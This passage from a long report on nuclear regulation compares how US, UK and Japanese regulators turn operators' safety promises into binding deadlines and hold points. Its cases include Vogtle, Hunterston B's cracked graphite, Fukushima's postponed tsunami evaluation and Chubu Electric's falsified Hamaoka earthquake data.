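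Careful drafting can prevent much of this trouble. In April 2012 the NRC granted the Farley plant in Alabama and the Braidwood plant in Illinois relief from a requirement. At the NRC's request, each operator had made a "regulatory commitment" to evaluate any flaws found in future inspections. The approvals were "subject to" that work, and NRC staff maintained that these two words made it binding, but they admitted that calling the same work a commitment could confuse people. When the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania requested similar relief that July, the project manager avoided this ambiguity by writing that the evaluation was "an obligation that is not changeable under the licensee's commitment management program".

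### Practice since the audit

Under the NRC's 2013 instructions, project managers should check commitments against plant records, such as completed work orders, revised procedures and drawings. They should also note exactly what the operator promised, because an operator that promised only to submit a request to modify a pump can meet that commitment without modifying the pump. Visiting the equipment remains optional, even though every branch chief in the audit had thought project managers should physically inspect the work.

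The instructions also include a lesson from Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where corrosion nearly breached the reactor vessel in 2002. Operators sometimes let an industry group negotiate with the NRC for all of them, which can make it unclear who has promised what. The group must therefore state that it has authority to make the commitment, or each operator must make its own in writing.

Promises made during licence renewal, when an operator asks to run a reactor beyond its original 40 years, get closer attention. Most are written into the safety analysis report or become licence conditions, and inspectors visit to verify them. The NRC (2022) inspected the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania for this purpose before Unit 1 began its extended period on 18 July 2022. The start of the extended period works as a deadline because the old licence term has a fixed end. Staff often still call these items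 commitments after they have become binding, and the instructions include a warning to project managers to check which change procedure applies.

The basic arrangement still appears to be in place, and operators still keep the lists of commitments. An NRC inspection procedure for licence renewal still directs inspectors to NEI 99-04 for changes to commitments and to 10 CFR 50.59 for changes to the safety analysis report. However, the NRC is rewriting many of its rules under a 2025 executive order, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) is tracking the changes.

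### Holding applicants to their own words

The NRC is stricter with hospitals, laboratories and industrial firms that use radioactive materials. A typical materials licence contains a condition that requires the holder to run its programme according to the statements and procedures in its own application. This single condition makes all of the applicant's promises legally binding.

NRC staff at first disagreed about whether to enforce promises that went beyond the agency's guides, which describe the minimum it will accept. A hospital might, for example, promise to test its radioactive sources for leaks every three months when the guide calls for every six, and then test them every five. In December 1982 the agency told inspectors in its western region not to cite a licensee in this position. The office in charge of materials safety objected, and in 1983 the NRC agreed to enforce such licence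 conditions even when they were stricter than the guides.

The hospital has to request an amendment to go back to six months, so the regulator learns of the change before it happens. A reactor operator changing a regulatory commitment may only have to update its own records.

The earlier policy made some sense. If the NRC punishes a hospital for missing a target it did not need to set, the next applicant may promise only the minimum in the guide. The NRC can then enforce the promises it receives, but they require less. It evidently preferred promises it could rely on, and a hospital with a fairly short application can amend them with modest work. A power reactor's safety analysis report runs to thousands of pages, so changes to it go through the 10 CFR 50.59 screening instead.

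### The duty to correct known faults

Reactor operators also have a binding duty that covers problems nobody foresaw when the NRC wrote the licence. Criterion XVI of the agency's quality assurance rules, in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, requires them to identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality" promptly. These include equipment failures, defective parts and departures from the approved design. If a condition is significant, the operator must also find the cause, keep it from happening again, and report the matter to management.

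Operators meet this duty through a corrective action programme. Anyone at the plant can file a written report of a problem. Other staff then grade the problem's importance, assign it an owner and set a repair date. The programme works much like the hazard log in the British defence guidance, except that the operator breaks the law if it leaves a serious entry unresolved for too long.

"Promptly" leaves room for dispute, much as "as soon as possible" does in the chemical rule. NRC inspectors consider how serious the fault is and when the operator first had a reasonable chance to fix it. If the repair requires a shutdown, the first reasonable chance is often the next refuelling, and an operator that waits longer needs a good reason.

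A forgotten promise can also lead to a legal duty through the corrective action programme. When a project manager finds a discrepancy during a commitment review, the NRC has the manager ask the operator to enter it in the programme. If the missed work has left safety equipment deficient, the operator must by law correct the recorded fault, even though the promise itself was not legally binding.

All this depends on people recognising a safety problem when they see it. At Davis-Besse, staff had recorded boric acid deposits on the lid of the reactor vessel for several years without establishing where the acid was coming from. In March 2002 workers discovered that it had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure. Evidence of the damage was in the plant's records, much as hazard H73 was in the Nimrod's. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine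 of $5.45 million, hundreds of times the average penalty twenty years later.

### The list that had to be finished before loading fuel

New reactors can face a much stricter deadline. Under the NRC's older system, a company got a permit to build a plant and later applied for a licence to operate it, so it could spend billions of dollars on construction and then have to argue about whether the plant was acceptable. In 1989 the agency introduced an alternative, 10 CFR Part 52, which lets it issue a single licence for both stages before construction starts.

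The NRC then needs assurance that the company builds what it described, so the licence lists inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each entry states a design feature, the check the company must carry out and the result that counts as a pass. The column for the feature is headed "design commitment", but this kind of commitment is part of the licence and binds the company.

As the company finishes each item, it sends the NRC a notice explaining how the plant meets the criterion. NRC staff review the notices and inspect a selection of the work. If something later undermines a completed item, such as a crew replacing a valve after the test, the company must report that too. It must also tell the agency, 225 days before it plans to load fuel, how it will complete any remaining items. It may not load fuel until the NRC has found that the plant meets all the acceptance criteria.

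Southern Nuclear's Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, licensed in February 2012, were the first reactors to complete this process. The NRC described its experience in its *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024). By the end, Unit 3 had about 400 items on its list and Unit 4 about 360. The NRC made its finding for Unit 3 on 3 August 2022, and the company began loading fuel that October. It made its finding for Unit 4 on 28 July 2023, and loading began in August.

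The NRC made its finding for Unit 3 within about a week of the company's last notice. It could act this quickly because it had spent years reviewing items as they arrived. This partly answers the worry that Larkfield's approval for one quarter's tests might arrive as the next quarter's tests fell due. A hold point need not cause a long wait if the regulator checks the evidence as the work proceeds.

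The project was years late and had cost more than $30 billion, so the pressure to finish was intense. Such pressure gives a company a strong reason to complete the list, but also some reason to declare an item complete too early. In 2021 NRC inspectors found that Southern Nuclear had not adequately identified faults in Unit 3's electrical installation and entered them in its corrective action programme. They also found safety-related cables too close to other cables. The company had to redo some of the work. The list gave the NRC a clear point at which it could stop the project, but the agency needed inspectors on site to find the wiring faults.

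The entries on the list stop being requirements once the NRC has made its finding. From then on, the operator of Vogtle has technical specifications, a safety analysis report and a corrective action programme like any other operator, and it can make regulatory commitments that the NRC does not track.

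## UK nuclear site licences: conditions that can stop a reactor

At Vogtle, the list of tests stopped binding the operator once the regulator cleared the plant to load fuel. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can set a hold point, which the operator needs ONR's permission to pass, at any stage of a reactor's life, including each time it shuts down for maintenance. In March 2018, an inspection at Hunterston B, a power station on the west coast of Scotland, found more cracking in the core of Reactor 3 than the operator had allowed for. ONR let the reactor restart about 29 months later.

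### What the law gives the regulator

The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* requires the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to attach to every nuclear site licence the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety. ONR can add, vary or revoke conditions at any time. A British licence has no expiry date, so there is no equivalent of the American renewal after 40 years, and ONR has to use the conditions to make an operator reassess an ageing plant.

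Breaking a condition is an offence under the Act, according to *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the nuclear regulator before ONR. Revoking the licence for a site with a fuelled reactor would be an awkward punishment, because the hazard would remain and ONR would have to supervise the site through directions, which it considers less flexible than licence conditions.

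Condition 31 lets the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) stop a reactor while leaving the licence in force, which is more useful than revoking the licence. If ONR directs a licensee to shut down a plant, the licensee must do so within the period ONR sets and cannot restart it without ONR's consent.

Licences typically carry the same 36 conditions, which ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces. Five of them do most to govern safety analysis:

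- **Condition 14, safety documentation.** The licensee must have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from design through to decommissioning.
- **Condition 15, periodic review.** The licensee must reassess its safety cases systematically. Full reviews usually come every ten years, but ONR can direct the licensee to do one at other intervals and choose what it covers.
- **Condition 22, modifications.** The licensee must grade each proposed change by its importance to safety and, where appropriate, divide the work into stages. ONR can require its consent before any stage begins.
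- **Condition 23, operating rules.** The safety case must identify the limits within which an operation is safe, and the licensee must stay within them at all times.
- **Condition 30, periodic shutdown.** The licensee must shut the plant down when its maintenance schedule requires. ONR can insist on giving consent before it starts up again.

Condition 22 controls modifications to a plant, and the licence defines a modification to include any change to a safety case. An operator that revises its argument for why a reactor is safe must therefore put the revision through the same controls as a physical change, such as installing a new pump.

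The licensee also needs a nuclear safety committee of at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of its operations. The licensee may reject the committee's advice but must tell ONR why. The Nimrod project team had no proper independent safety adviser and did not have to explain its decisions to anyone.

### How ONR creates a hold point

ONR has six formal powers under the conditions, and exercises them through written documents called licence instruments.

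| Power | What ONR does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Names an activity or document that will need its permission | Stages of a modification |
| Notification | Tells the licensee to submit a safety case and wait | Starting to operate a new plant |
| Consent | Lets the licensee go past a hold point | Start-up after a periodic shutdown |
| Approval | Fixes a document so that the licensee cannot change it alone | Parts of a maintenance schedule |
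| Direction | Orders the licensee to do something or to stop | Halting a modification |
| Agreement | Relaxes a requirement | A longer interval between shutdowns |

A hold point usually needs two of these. ONR might first specify that a reactor needs ONR's consent to start up after maintenance, and the reactor then stays off until ONR consents. A direction to halt work has a similar effect, since the licensee needs consent to resume. An approval does not delay any particular job, but it stops a licensee from loosening its own procedures for convenience.

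ONR finds these powers inflexible and often unnecessary. For much of its work it relies instead on "derived powers", which licensees give it by committing in their own procedures to wait for its permission. For less important jobs, an email or the minutes of a meeting can set the hold point. The most common formal permission under derived powers is also called an agreement, but it lets an activity begin rather than relaxing a requirement.

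A licensee could avoid scrutiny under this system by splitting a large change into several small ones, each too minor to need permission. ONR advises its inspectors to watch for this and to occasionally sample the work that licensees have placed in the lower categories.

### A list that the regulator keeps

ONR's system for tracking open items has its origins in a factory explosion. In May 2004 gas escaped from a poorly maintained, inaccessible pipe at the ICL Plastics works in Glasgow and exploded, killing nine people and injuring 33. Lord Gill, who led the inquiry, criticised HSE for not appreciating the significance of the buried pipe, not following up its visits promptly, and accepting a compromise that dealt with the more accessible parts of the gas system.

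ONR responded by creating a database of what it calls regulatory issues. Under ONR's *Management of Regulatory Issues* (2025), these include any matter that could weaken safety or security, or raise doubts about a licensee's compliance. Inspectors must record every issue they find and propose a grade from 1 to 4, which managers must confirm. Level 4 covers minor shortfalls, Level 3 includes routine failures to comply, and Level 2 includes anything serious enough for ONR to withhold a permission. Level 1 issues might end operations at a site or lead to a prosecution, and ONR's most senior staff oversee them.

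A named inspector owns each issue, usually the one who found it, but the licensee must fix the problem. The inspector and the licensee agree on a set of actions, and for each one they record a due date and the evidence that will show it is complete. The inspector normally reviews progress at least every three months. Due dates can change, but the inspector must record the reason, and managers must agree to any significant change to the actions on an issue above Level 4.

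If the work stalls, managers can raise the grade, which brings in more senior people at both ONR and the licensee. ONR and the licensee separately rate progress as red, amber or green, and a senior manager investigates if their ratings differ.

To close an issue, the inspector cites the evidence for each action, judges whether that evidence is good enough, and writes a statement that another inspector could follow. Managers must endorse the closure of anything above Level 4. The licensee cannot close an issue in ONR's database, so it cannot end the matter by rejecting a recommendation, the way an employer can under the American chemical rule.

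The software marks late actions in red only after the final due date has passed, so an inspector who relied on the colours could miss an earlier deadline. The procedure includes a warning about this.

American staff had called it impractical to keep a register of every operator's promises. ONR's list is narrower because it contains only problems that inspectors have raised, so it misses anything they have not noticed. But someone at the regulator is supposed to check each recorded item every few months, whereas the American promise of 1979 went 28 years without anyone assigned to check it.

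### Cracks at Hunterston B

Each of Hunterston B's two reactors has a core of about 3,000 graphite bricks, stacked to form channels for the fuel and the control rods. The graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. Radiation makes the bricks shrink and eventually crack, as engineers had long expected. If enough bricks crack, the channels could bend out of shape, particularly in an earthquake, and stop the control rods from going in to shut the reactor down.

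According to ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), the safety case in force in early 2018 included an "operational allowance" of 350 bricks with cracks running from top to bottom. Analysis by EDF, the operator, showed that the core would still work with 700 such bricks, and the difference was a safety margin. EDF used inspections and forecasts of cracking to decide how long the reactor could run, and ONR accepted this method as long as the forecast stayed within the allowance for the whole period.

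The inspection in March 2018 found more than 350 cracked bricks in Reactor 3, though well under 700, so the forecast had been too optimistic. The reactor was already off for the inspection. The count exceeded the limit of 350 that EDF itself had written, so EDF kept the reactor off while it prepared a new safety case.

In the new safety case, EDF had to forecast cautiously how many bricks would have cracked by the end of the next operating period, prove that the core could cope with more damage than that, and show a clear margin between the two. It inspected 68 fuel channels in 2019 and another ten in April 2020, and updated its computer model of how the buildings would behave in an earthquake. It also had to consider bricks that had cracked in several places, and whether loose pieces of graphite could interfere with cooling or handling the fuel.

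In its new analysis, EDF calculated that the core could tolerate 1,331 cracked bricks, about 44% of the total. ONR's specialists in graphite, civil engineering and reactor faults assessed the case and concluded that the control rods would still enter the core, both in normal operation and in an earthquake of a severity expected once in 10,000 years. The reactor also had 12 control rods that were more flexible than the others, and a nitrogen system as a backup.

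### Two permissions and a six-month limit

EDF needed two permissions to restart the reactor. One was an agreement to the new safety case, which ONR gave under derived powers. The other was a formal consent under Condition 30, needed because the reactor was also due for the maintenance shutdown its schedule required every three years.

That shutdown should have begun by 30 November 2018. ONR's *Hunterston B Reactor 3 Periodic Shutdown 2019* (2020) records that before that date EDF asked for another year, and ONR agreed in a numbered licence instrument. EDF did the main work between February and April 2019. This deadline moved, like many in earlier cases, but EDF needed ONR's agreement first, and the reactor was not running in the meantime. Because it had been idle for so long, ONR also checked that the staff were still ready to operate it safely.

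In August 2020 ONR (2020) allowed Reactor 3 to run until its core had produced a total of 16.425 terawatt-days of energy since it first started, which would take about six months. The reactor then had to stop, and EDF would need new inspections and another safety case to continue.

ONR's specialists had also made recommendations for any future safety case. They did not think these needed to delay the restart, so ONR put them in its issues database. Reactor 3 therefore went back into service with open items, as the Nimrod had, but in this case the regulator's specialists had considered them before the restart, and the permission would run out in about six months.

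In April 2021, ONR allowed both reactors to run for a final period of about six months each, after which EDF was to remove their fuel (ONR, 2021). A permission that expires in this way would also give Larkfield's regulator the hold point it lacked.

### Did EDF move the goalposts?

According to *Cracks in Hunterston nuclear reactor predicted to rise to 1,000*, a critical report on the restart by the Scottish news site The Ferret, EDF's pessimistic estimate was 570 cracks in August 2020, rising to 781 after six months and 943 after a year. EDF had also scrapped the limit of 350 cracks that had kept the reactor shut, and the reactor restarted with an estimated 63% more cracks than that limit.

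The old figures described how much damage EDF had so far analysed and found tolerable, not the point at which the core would fail. Raising them is legitimate if better analysis shows that a core can tolerate more, and ONR had its own specialists check the work. The margin is harder to judge. The old case allowed up to half of the damage EDF had shown to be tolerable (350 bricks out of 700). The six-month forecast in the new case was about 59% of the tolerable damage (781 out of 1,331), although the gap in the number of bricks was larger (550 compared with 350).

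Scrapping the allowance also removed a warning level well below the level of tolerable damage. ONR instead set a fixed end to its permission, so the reactor must stop even if nobody has counted the cracks. However, the length of a safe run still depends on a forecast, and EDF's previous forecast had been too low. That is a good reason to keep runs short, as ONR did.

Under this system, an operator with an ageing reactor could keep producing analyses that justify a higher limit. EDF's stated strategy was to develop its safety case to allow for more damage as the core aged. The limit becomes a formality unless the regulator has enough expertise to reject a poor analysis.

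### Why the conditions ask for "adequate arrangements"

In the 2017 handbook, 21 of the 36 conditions require a licensee to have "adequate arrangements" for something, such as training staff or controlling modifications, rather than telling it exactly what to do. The licensee writes these arrangements and then has to follow them.

Most licence conditions set goals and leave the details to the licensee. ONR's main reason, given in *LC 6* (2025), a guide for inspectors, is that whoever runs a dangerous plant should remain responsible for its safety. Setting goals is also practical, because the same wording has to suit power stations, fuel factories and submarine dockyards, and ONR wants each to have arrangements in proportion to its hazards. A detailed rule written for a power station might be useless at a dockyard.

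To guard against a licensee writing itself an easy set of rules, ONR can require it to submit any part of its arrangements for approval. The licensee then cannot change that part without ONR's approval. This resembles the American practice of holding hospitals to the promises in their licence applications, except that ONR chooses which promises need its approval to change.

Another problem is that what counts as "adequate" depends on an inspector's opinion. For its most contentious decisions, ONR can ask at least two other people for written views, which they must not discuss with each other until all have replied. This reduces the risk that colleagues will simply agree with one another, but ONR uses the process only in exceptional circumstances.

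Prosecutions are few, which may be partly due to the wording of the conditions, because it is harder to prove in court that an arrangement was inadequate than that somebody missed a date. ONR also needs the courts less than a regulator that relies on fines. EDF lost about 29 months of output from Reactor 3 without a trial or a shutdown order from ONR.

A review for the UK government (2022) concluded that ONR was carrying out its purposes effectively. The reviewers worked remotely because of the pandemic, using shared documents, video meetings and phone calls, so they could judge ONR's procedures better than its inspections.

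### The taskforce of 2025 and the cost of waiting

Recent criticism has come mainly from people who think nuclear regulation is too strict. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, argued in a November 2025 report that complicated and overly cautious regulation had helped make Britain one of the most expensive countries in which to build nuclear power stations. It proposed a single commission to lead on decisions that several regulators now share.

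Mike Finnerty, ONR's chief executive, replied in the foreword to ONR's April 2026 licensing guide. He thought the taskforce had found areas where ONR could be ambitious and become more efficient, but defended the existing process as robust and proportionate. According to the guide, the government's response could significantly change how new nuclear projects are regulated.

*Review of new nuclear build approval processes*, a separate study by the nuclear research advisory board NIRAB, rated licensing "amber" and recommended that ONR publish guidance on less familiar projects, such as sites with several reactors.

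Hunterston is weak evidence for either side of this argument. EDF spent much of the 29 months inspecting the core and building its case, so ONR was not responsible for all of the delay. The reactor was also near the end of its life, while the taskforce was mostly worried about new ones.

For new reactors, ONR typically sets hold points before the builder pours the first concrete for an important structure, before fuel arrives, and before the first chain reaction. ONR sets the hold on concrete, even though nothing on the site is radioactive yet, because a company that has already built something can argue that a safer design would now cost too much. The Nimrod aircraft shows how long a bad layout can last once it is built. Waiting for permission at this stage costs much less than demolishing a finished building.

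Licensees can avoid some delay by following ONR's advice to submit their safety cases early enough that construction does not have to wait for ONR's answer. Reviewing drafts would save more time, and ONR sometimes accepts a nearly finished draft when a project is urgent. Its inspectors may read the draft but are not supposed to comment until the licensee formally submits the final version, because ONR does not want to judge a safety case that its own staff helped to write.

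## Japan before and after Fukushima: a safety re-evaluation without a binding deadline

EDF had to keep Hunterston's Reactor 3 off until ONR accepted a new safety case, but Japanese reactors kept running when their regulator asked for a similar reassessment. In September 2006, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) told operators to check their existing plants against new earthquake guidelines. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had not finished the check at Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the plant's power. Three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

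Two official inquiries examined why the plant was so badly prepared. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission (NAIIC), which published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The cabinet appointed an Investigation Committee, whose *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) put the tsunami's height at more than 15 metres.

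### What the regulator had asked for

The earthquake guidelines came from the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body that reviewed NISA's licensing decisions. The cabinet's committee explains in *事故の未然防止、被害の拡大防止に関連して検討する必要がある事項*, a chapter on what might have prevented the accident, that these guidelines were internal rules for the reviews and did not count as regulatory requirements. But NISA also applied them to applications for new reactors, so applicants had to satisfy them in practice. Owners of existing reactors already had permission, so a late re-check did not delay any approval.

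NAIIC found that NISA knew many plants needed strengthening but left operators to do it on their own initiative. The re-check was therefore about as binding as a regulatory commitment in the United States, although in Japan the regulator had asked for the work.

TEPCO originally planned to submit only a final report. After a strong earthquake hit another of its plants in July 2007, it decided to produce an interim report by March 2008 to reassure the public early, according to a 2012 TEPCO account. The interim report covered one of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors, Unit 5. TEPCO had designed the plant in the 1960s for a peak ground acceleration of 265 gal (about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) and now assumed 600 gal. But it checked only the reactor building and seven of the many pieces of safety-related equipment. NISA accepted the report in 2009. In June that year, TEPCO submitted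 similarly limited reports for the other five reactors.

The final report was officially due that same month, but NAIIC found that TEPCO had internally postponed it to January 2016. TEPCO had learned from the interim work that much of its equipment needed reinforcement, yet by March 2011 it had reinforced nothing at Units 1 to 3. NISA had tacitly consented to the delay.

It is uncertain how much the missing earthquake work contributed to the accident. Sensors under Unit 2 recorded 550 gal, more than the re-check had predicted for that spot. TEPCO later calculated that the shaking had strained the building's walls to about a fifth of the permitted limit, and that stress in the worst-affected pipe had reached 208 megapascals, below the limit of 360. The Investigation Committee cautioned that these were estimates, because nobody could inspect most of the equipment. NAIIC thought the shaking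 might have caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1.

The tsunami did far more damage, and TEPCO had left tsunamis out of its interim reports. According to TEPCO's timeline, the company would evaluate them in the final report.

### The tsunami estimate of 2008

When TEPCO applied to build Fukushima Daiichi, it assumed the water would rise no higher than about 3.1 metres, based on the 1960 tsunami from Chile. It put the emergency seawater pumps on ground 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings at 10 metres.

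In 2002 a panel of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis. TEPCO used it to predict waves of up to 5.7 metres, and raised the bases of some pump motors at Unit 6 to 5.8 metres. The method started from tsunamis with reliable written records, so it left out older ones, however large. The panel's chairman had asked whether a bigger wave would cause critical problems. The secretariat, which included TEPCO, replied that the aim was a height at which important equipment would not flood. The panel added no further safety factor, reasoning that its calculated heights already averaged about twice those of past tsunamis.

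A few months later a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, challenged the assumption behind this method. It thought an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan, as TEPCO acknowledges in another report. This included the stretch off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. The engineers' panel deferred this possibility to a longer study of probabilities.

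The re-check reopened the question because the 2006 guidelines required operators to consider tsunamis that were "extremely rare" but reasonable to assume. The guidelines did not define "extremely rare". In 2008 TEPCO had engineers calculate the tsunami that the hypothetical earthquake would cause at Fukushima Daiichi. They estimated a height of up to 15.7 metres, well above the ground under the reactor buildings.

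Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division, saw the figure that June, as did Masao Yoshida, who would be running the plant when the real tsunami struck. In July Muto decided that TEPCO would ask the civil engineers' society to study the matter before the company built any defences.

One reason to want more study was that no one had a model of an earthquake off Fukushima, so the engineers had used a model of an 1896 earthquake further north. But the society's panel worked in three-year periods, and the one in which it took up the question ran until March 2012. Many of the panel's members worked for power companies, and NAIIC considered their involvement in the earlier method improper.

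TEPCO also did nothing to protect the plant while it waited. The International Atomic Energy Agency later criticised the company for this, and NISA for not demanding prompt action, according to a news report reposted by ICSF. Unlike EDF at Hunterston, TEPCO kept its reactors running in the meantime. If it had moved some emergency generators uphill or fitted watertight doors, it could have continued the study with less risk to the plant.

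TEPCO briefed NISA in August and September 2009 on a different tsunami, which had struck the coast in 869. The company did not give the agency the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

NISA had good reason to press for action even without that number. NAIIC found that the agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA did not tell the public and kept no records of its discussions with TEPCO. Outsiders could not have known that the tsunami evaluation was still open or that TEPCO had postponed it to 2016.

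### What the courts decided

Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' review panel forced a criminal trial of Muto and two other former executives. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019. It doubted the reliability of the 2002 earthquake forecast and held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty to have had a duty to shut the plant down. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. The third defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died before the ruling.

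TEPCO's shareholders sued over the same decisions and had much more success at first. In July 2022 the district court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The judges in this case thought the forecast was reliable enough to act on and that watertight doors could probably have prevented the disaster. Their main objection was that TEPCO had done nothing while the engineers' society deliberated. The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment in June 2025, again because it thought the forecast was too weak to create a duty to stop the reactors.

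Evacuees sued the state for failing to make TEPCO act, and won in three of the four high court cases that reached the Supreme Court. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled against them three to one. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered defences, TEPCO would have built a sea wall designed for the tsunami in the 2008 estimate, and the actual tsunami was so much larger that it would have flooded the plant anyway. The dissenting judge thought the government should have required watertight buildings as well.

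The judges who acquitted the executives mostly asked whether TEPCO should have shut the plant down, which is a lot to demand based on one disputed forecast. The first judgment in the shareholders' case was based on a more modest duty, to take cheaper precautions until the study was finished, and TEPCO's defence is much weaker on that point. The Supreme Court majority in the evacuees' case avoided the issue by assuming that a sea wall was the only precaution the company would have taken.

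### A new regulator with power over old plants

Before 2011 the industry fought hard against "backfitting", or making existing plants meet new standards. NAIIC found that operators feared it would interrupt operations and help people who were suing them. If a company had to strengthen a reactor, its opponents could argue that the old design had been unsafe. NISA had a similar problem because it had repeatedly told the public that the existing plants were safe. It was also part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

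In June 2012 the Diet changed the law to require operators to keep existing reactors in line with current standards, and the regulator could order the shutdown of any that fell short. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a new body outside the ministry, replaced NISA that September. Its new standards took effect in July 2013, when almost every reactor in the country was already shut down. Before restarting a reactor, an operator had to obtain approval of its safety design and then of its construction plan, and pass inspections.

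The NRA allowed extra time for one expensive item, a fortified back-up control centre from which staff could cool the reactor after a terrorist attack. Operators initially had until July 2018. The NRA changed this in November 2015 to five years from the approval of each plant's construction plan, because its own safety reviews were taking longer than expected. Kyushu Electric's Sendai 1 in south-western Japan, the first reactor to restart under the new rules, had received that approval in March 2015, so it faced the first deadline, on 17 March 2020.

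By April 2019 several companies had warned that they would be late. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that some had to clear a hill or dig a tunnel before they could build. Kyushu Electric expected to miss its deadline by about a year. The NRA refused to extend the deadline again. An overdue plant would be in "non-conformity with the requirements", in the words of an NRA presentation, and the NRA could order it to stop operating.

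Kyushu Electric shut down Sendai 1 on 16 March 2020, a day before the deadline for completing its emergency facilities. It was the first Japanese reactor to shut down because such facilities would not be ready on time, according to World Nuclear News' *Kyushu misses deadline for Sendai 1 emergency facilities* (2020). The company finished the facilities and restarted the reactor that November, ahead of the December date that The Japan Times (2020) had reported.

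The penalty was large and almost certain. The 890-megawatt reactor produces about 21 gigawatt-hours a day at full power, and all of that output was lost, although the company used part of the time for routine inspections it would have needed anyway. A missed deadline was also easy to detect, because an inspector can see whether a building is finished. The NRA could order a shutdown if the centre was still incomplete a week before the deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Sendai 1 returns to operation with emergency control room*.

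If the NRA had given way in 2020, the other operators would have had little reason to hurry. Sendai 1 was no more dangerous on 17 March than it had been a week earlier, and it had run without the centre for more than four years. But most deadlines do not mark a sudden rise in risk, and TEPCO could have said the same about every month by which it postponed its tsunami evaluation.

Even so, the rule was better at keeping late plants from running than at making companies build on time. Of the 12 reactors that now have the centres, only one, Oi 4, met its deadline, according to Malay Mail (2026). Excavating a hillside takes a long time whatever the penalty, and the 2015 extension may have encouraged operators to expect another.

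The NRA has since loosened the rule. In April 2026 it proposed counting the five years from the start of commercial operation, and in August it said it would go ahead. This spares Onagawa 2, in northern Japan, a shutdown in December. The deadline for TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 moves back about 19 months, from September 2029 to April 2031. The change does not help reactors that have already missed their deadlines, so Unit 7 at the same plant, whose deadline passed on 13 October 2025, must stay shut down until its centre is ready, the industry association JAIF reports.

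The new starting point has some logic, since an idle reactor is less dangerous than a running one and its owner may wait years for permission to restart. In Adnkronos' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026), the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, defends the change as realistic and denies that it lowers the quality of safety measures. But the change also helps an operator that was about to miss its deadline, while doing nothing for owners a year or so behind, and the next operator in difficulty may reasonably ask for the same treatment. The NRA did at least consult the public before making the change, whereas TEPCO had moved its own deadline in private.

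### Hamaoka: false data in a binding review

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands on the Pacific coast of central Japan, above the zone where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company shut it down in 2011 at the government's request and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. It could not restart them until the NRA accepted its estimate of the strongest shaking the plant might experience.

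In 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it had made this estimate by generating 20 sets of artificial seismic waves under different conditions and choosing the one closest to the average as representative. Its employees had actually picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average. Lawyers on an independent committee confirmed this in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

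This is hard to detect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model produces waves with peaks between 800 and 1,600 gal, averaging 1,200. An engineer who wants to design for 1,000 picks a wave with that peak and 19 others that also average about 1,000. The regulator receives 20 genuine results, with the chosen one in the middle. To catch the engineer, the regulator would have to see the discarded waves, generate its own, or fix in advance which 20 calculations would count.

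The NRA broadly approved Chubu's estimate of 1,200 gal in September 2023. It learned of the fraud from a whistleblower in February 2025, and Chubu admitted it that December, according to The Japan News' *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026). In The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026), Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineer at Nagaoka University of Technology, suggested that few people inside Chubu could check the work because the subject was so specialised. The independent committee found that pressure staff felt from senior management was another cause, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

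Chubu's misconduct continued after the NRA began investigating. NRA staff found that the company had overwritten data. Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up*, 2026). The independent committee examined 225 suspect assessments and confirmed false explanations, concealment or other improper conduct in at least 208. It could not judge the other 17 because too few records remained.

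The hold point kept both reactors off throughout, so nobody was exposed to an operating plant with a false earthquake estimate. But without the whistleblower, the NRA might well have let Chubu restart them on the basis of that estimate. The NRA had the legal power NISA lacked and had spent years on the review, yet it was checking calculations that the company had selected, a position similar to QinetiQ's with the Nimrod.

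In September 2026 Chubu announced that its president and chairman would resign and that it would withdraw the restart applications. *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (Zhang, 2026) cites Japanese media reports of 1 December that the NRA's staff had put the violation in the most serious of four categories and that the authority would probably penalise the company by the end of the year. The NRA could no longer penalise Chubu by refusing the applications, because the company had already given them up.

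## US medicines: the same kind of study as a voluntary commitment and as a legal requirement

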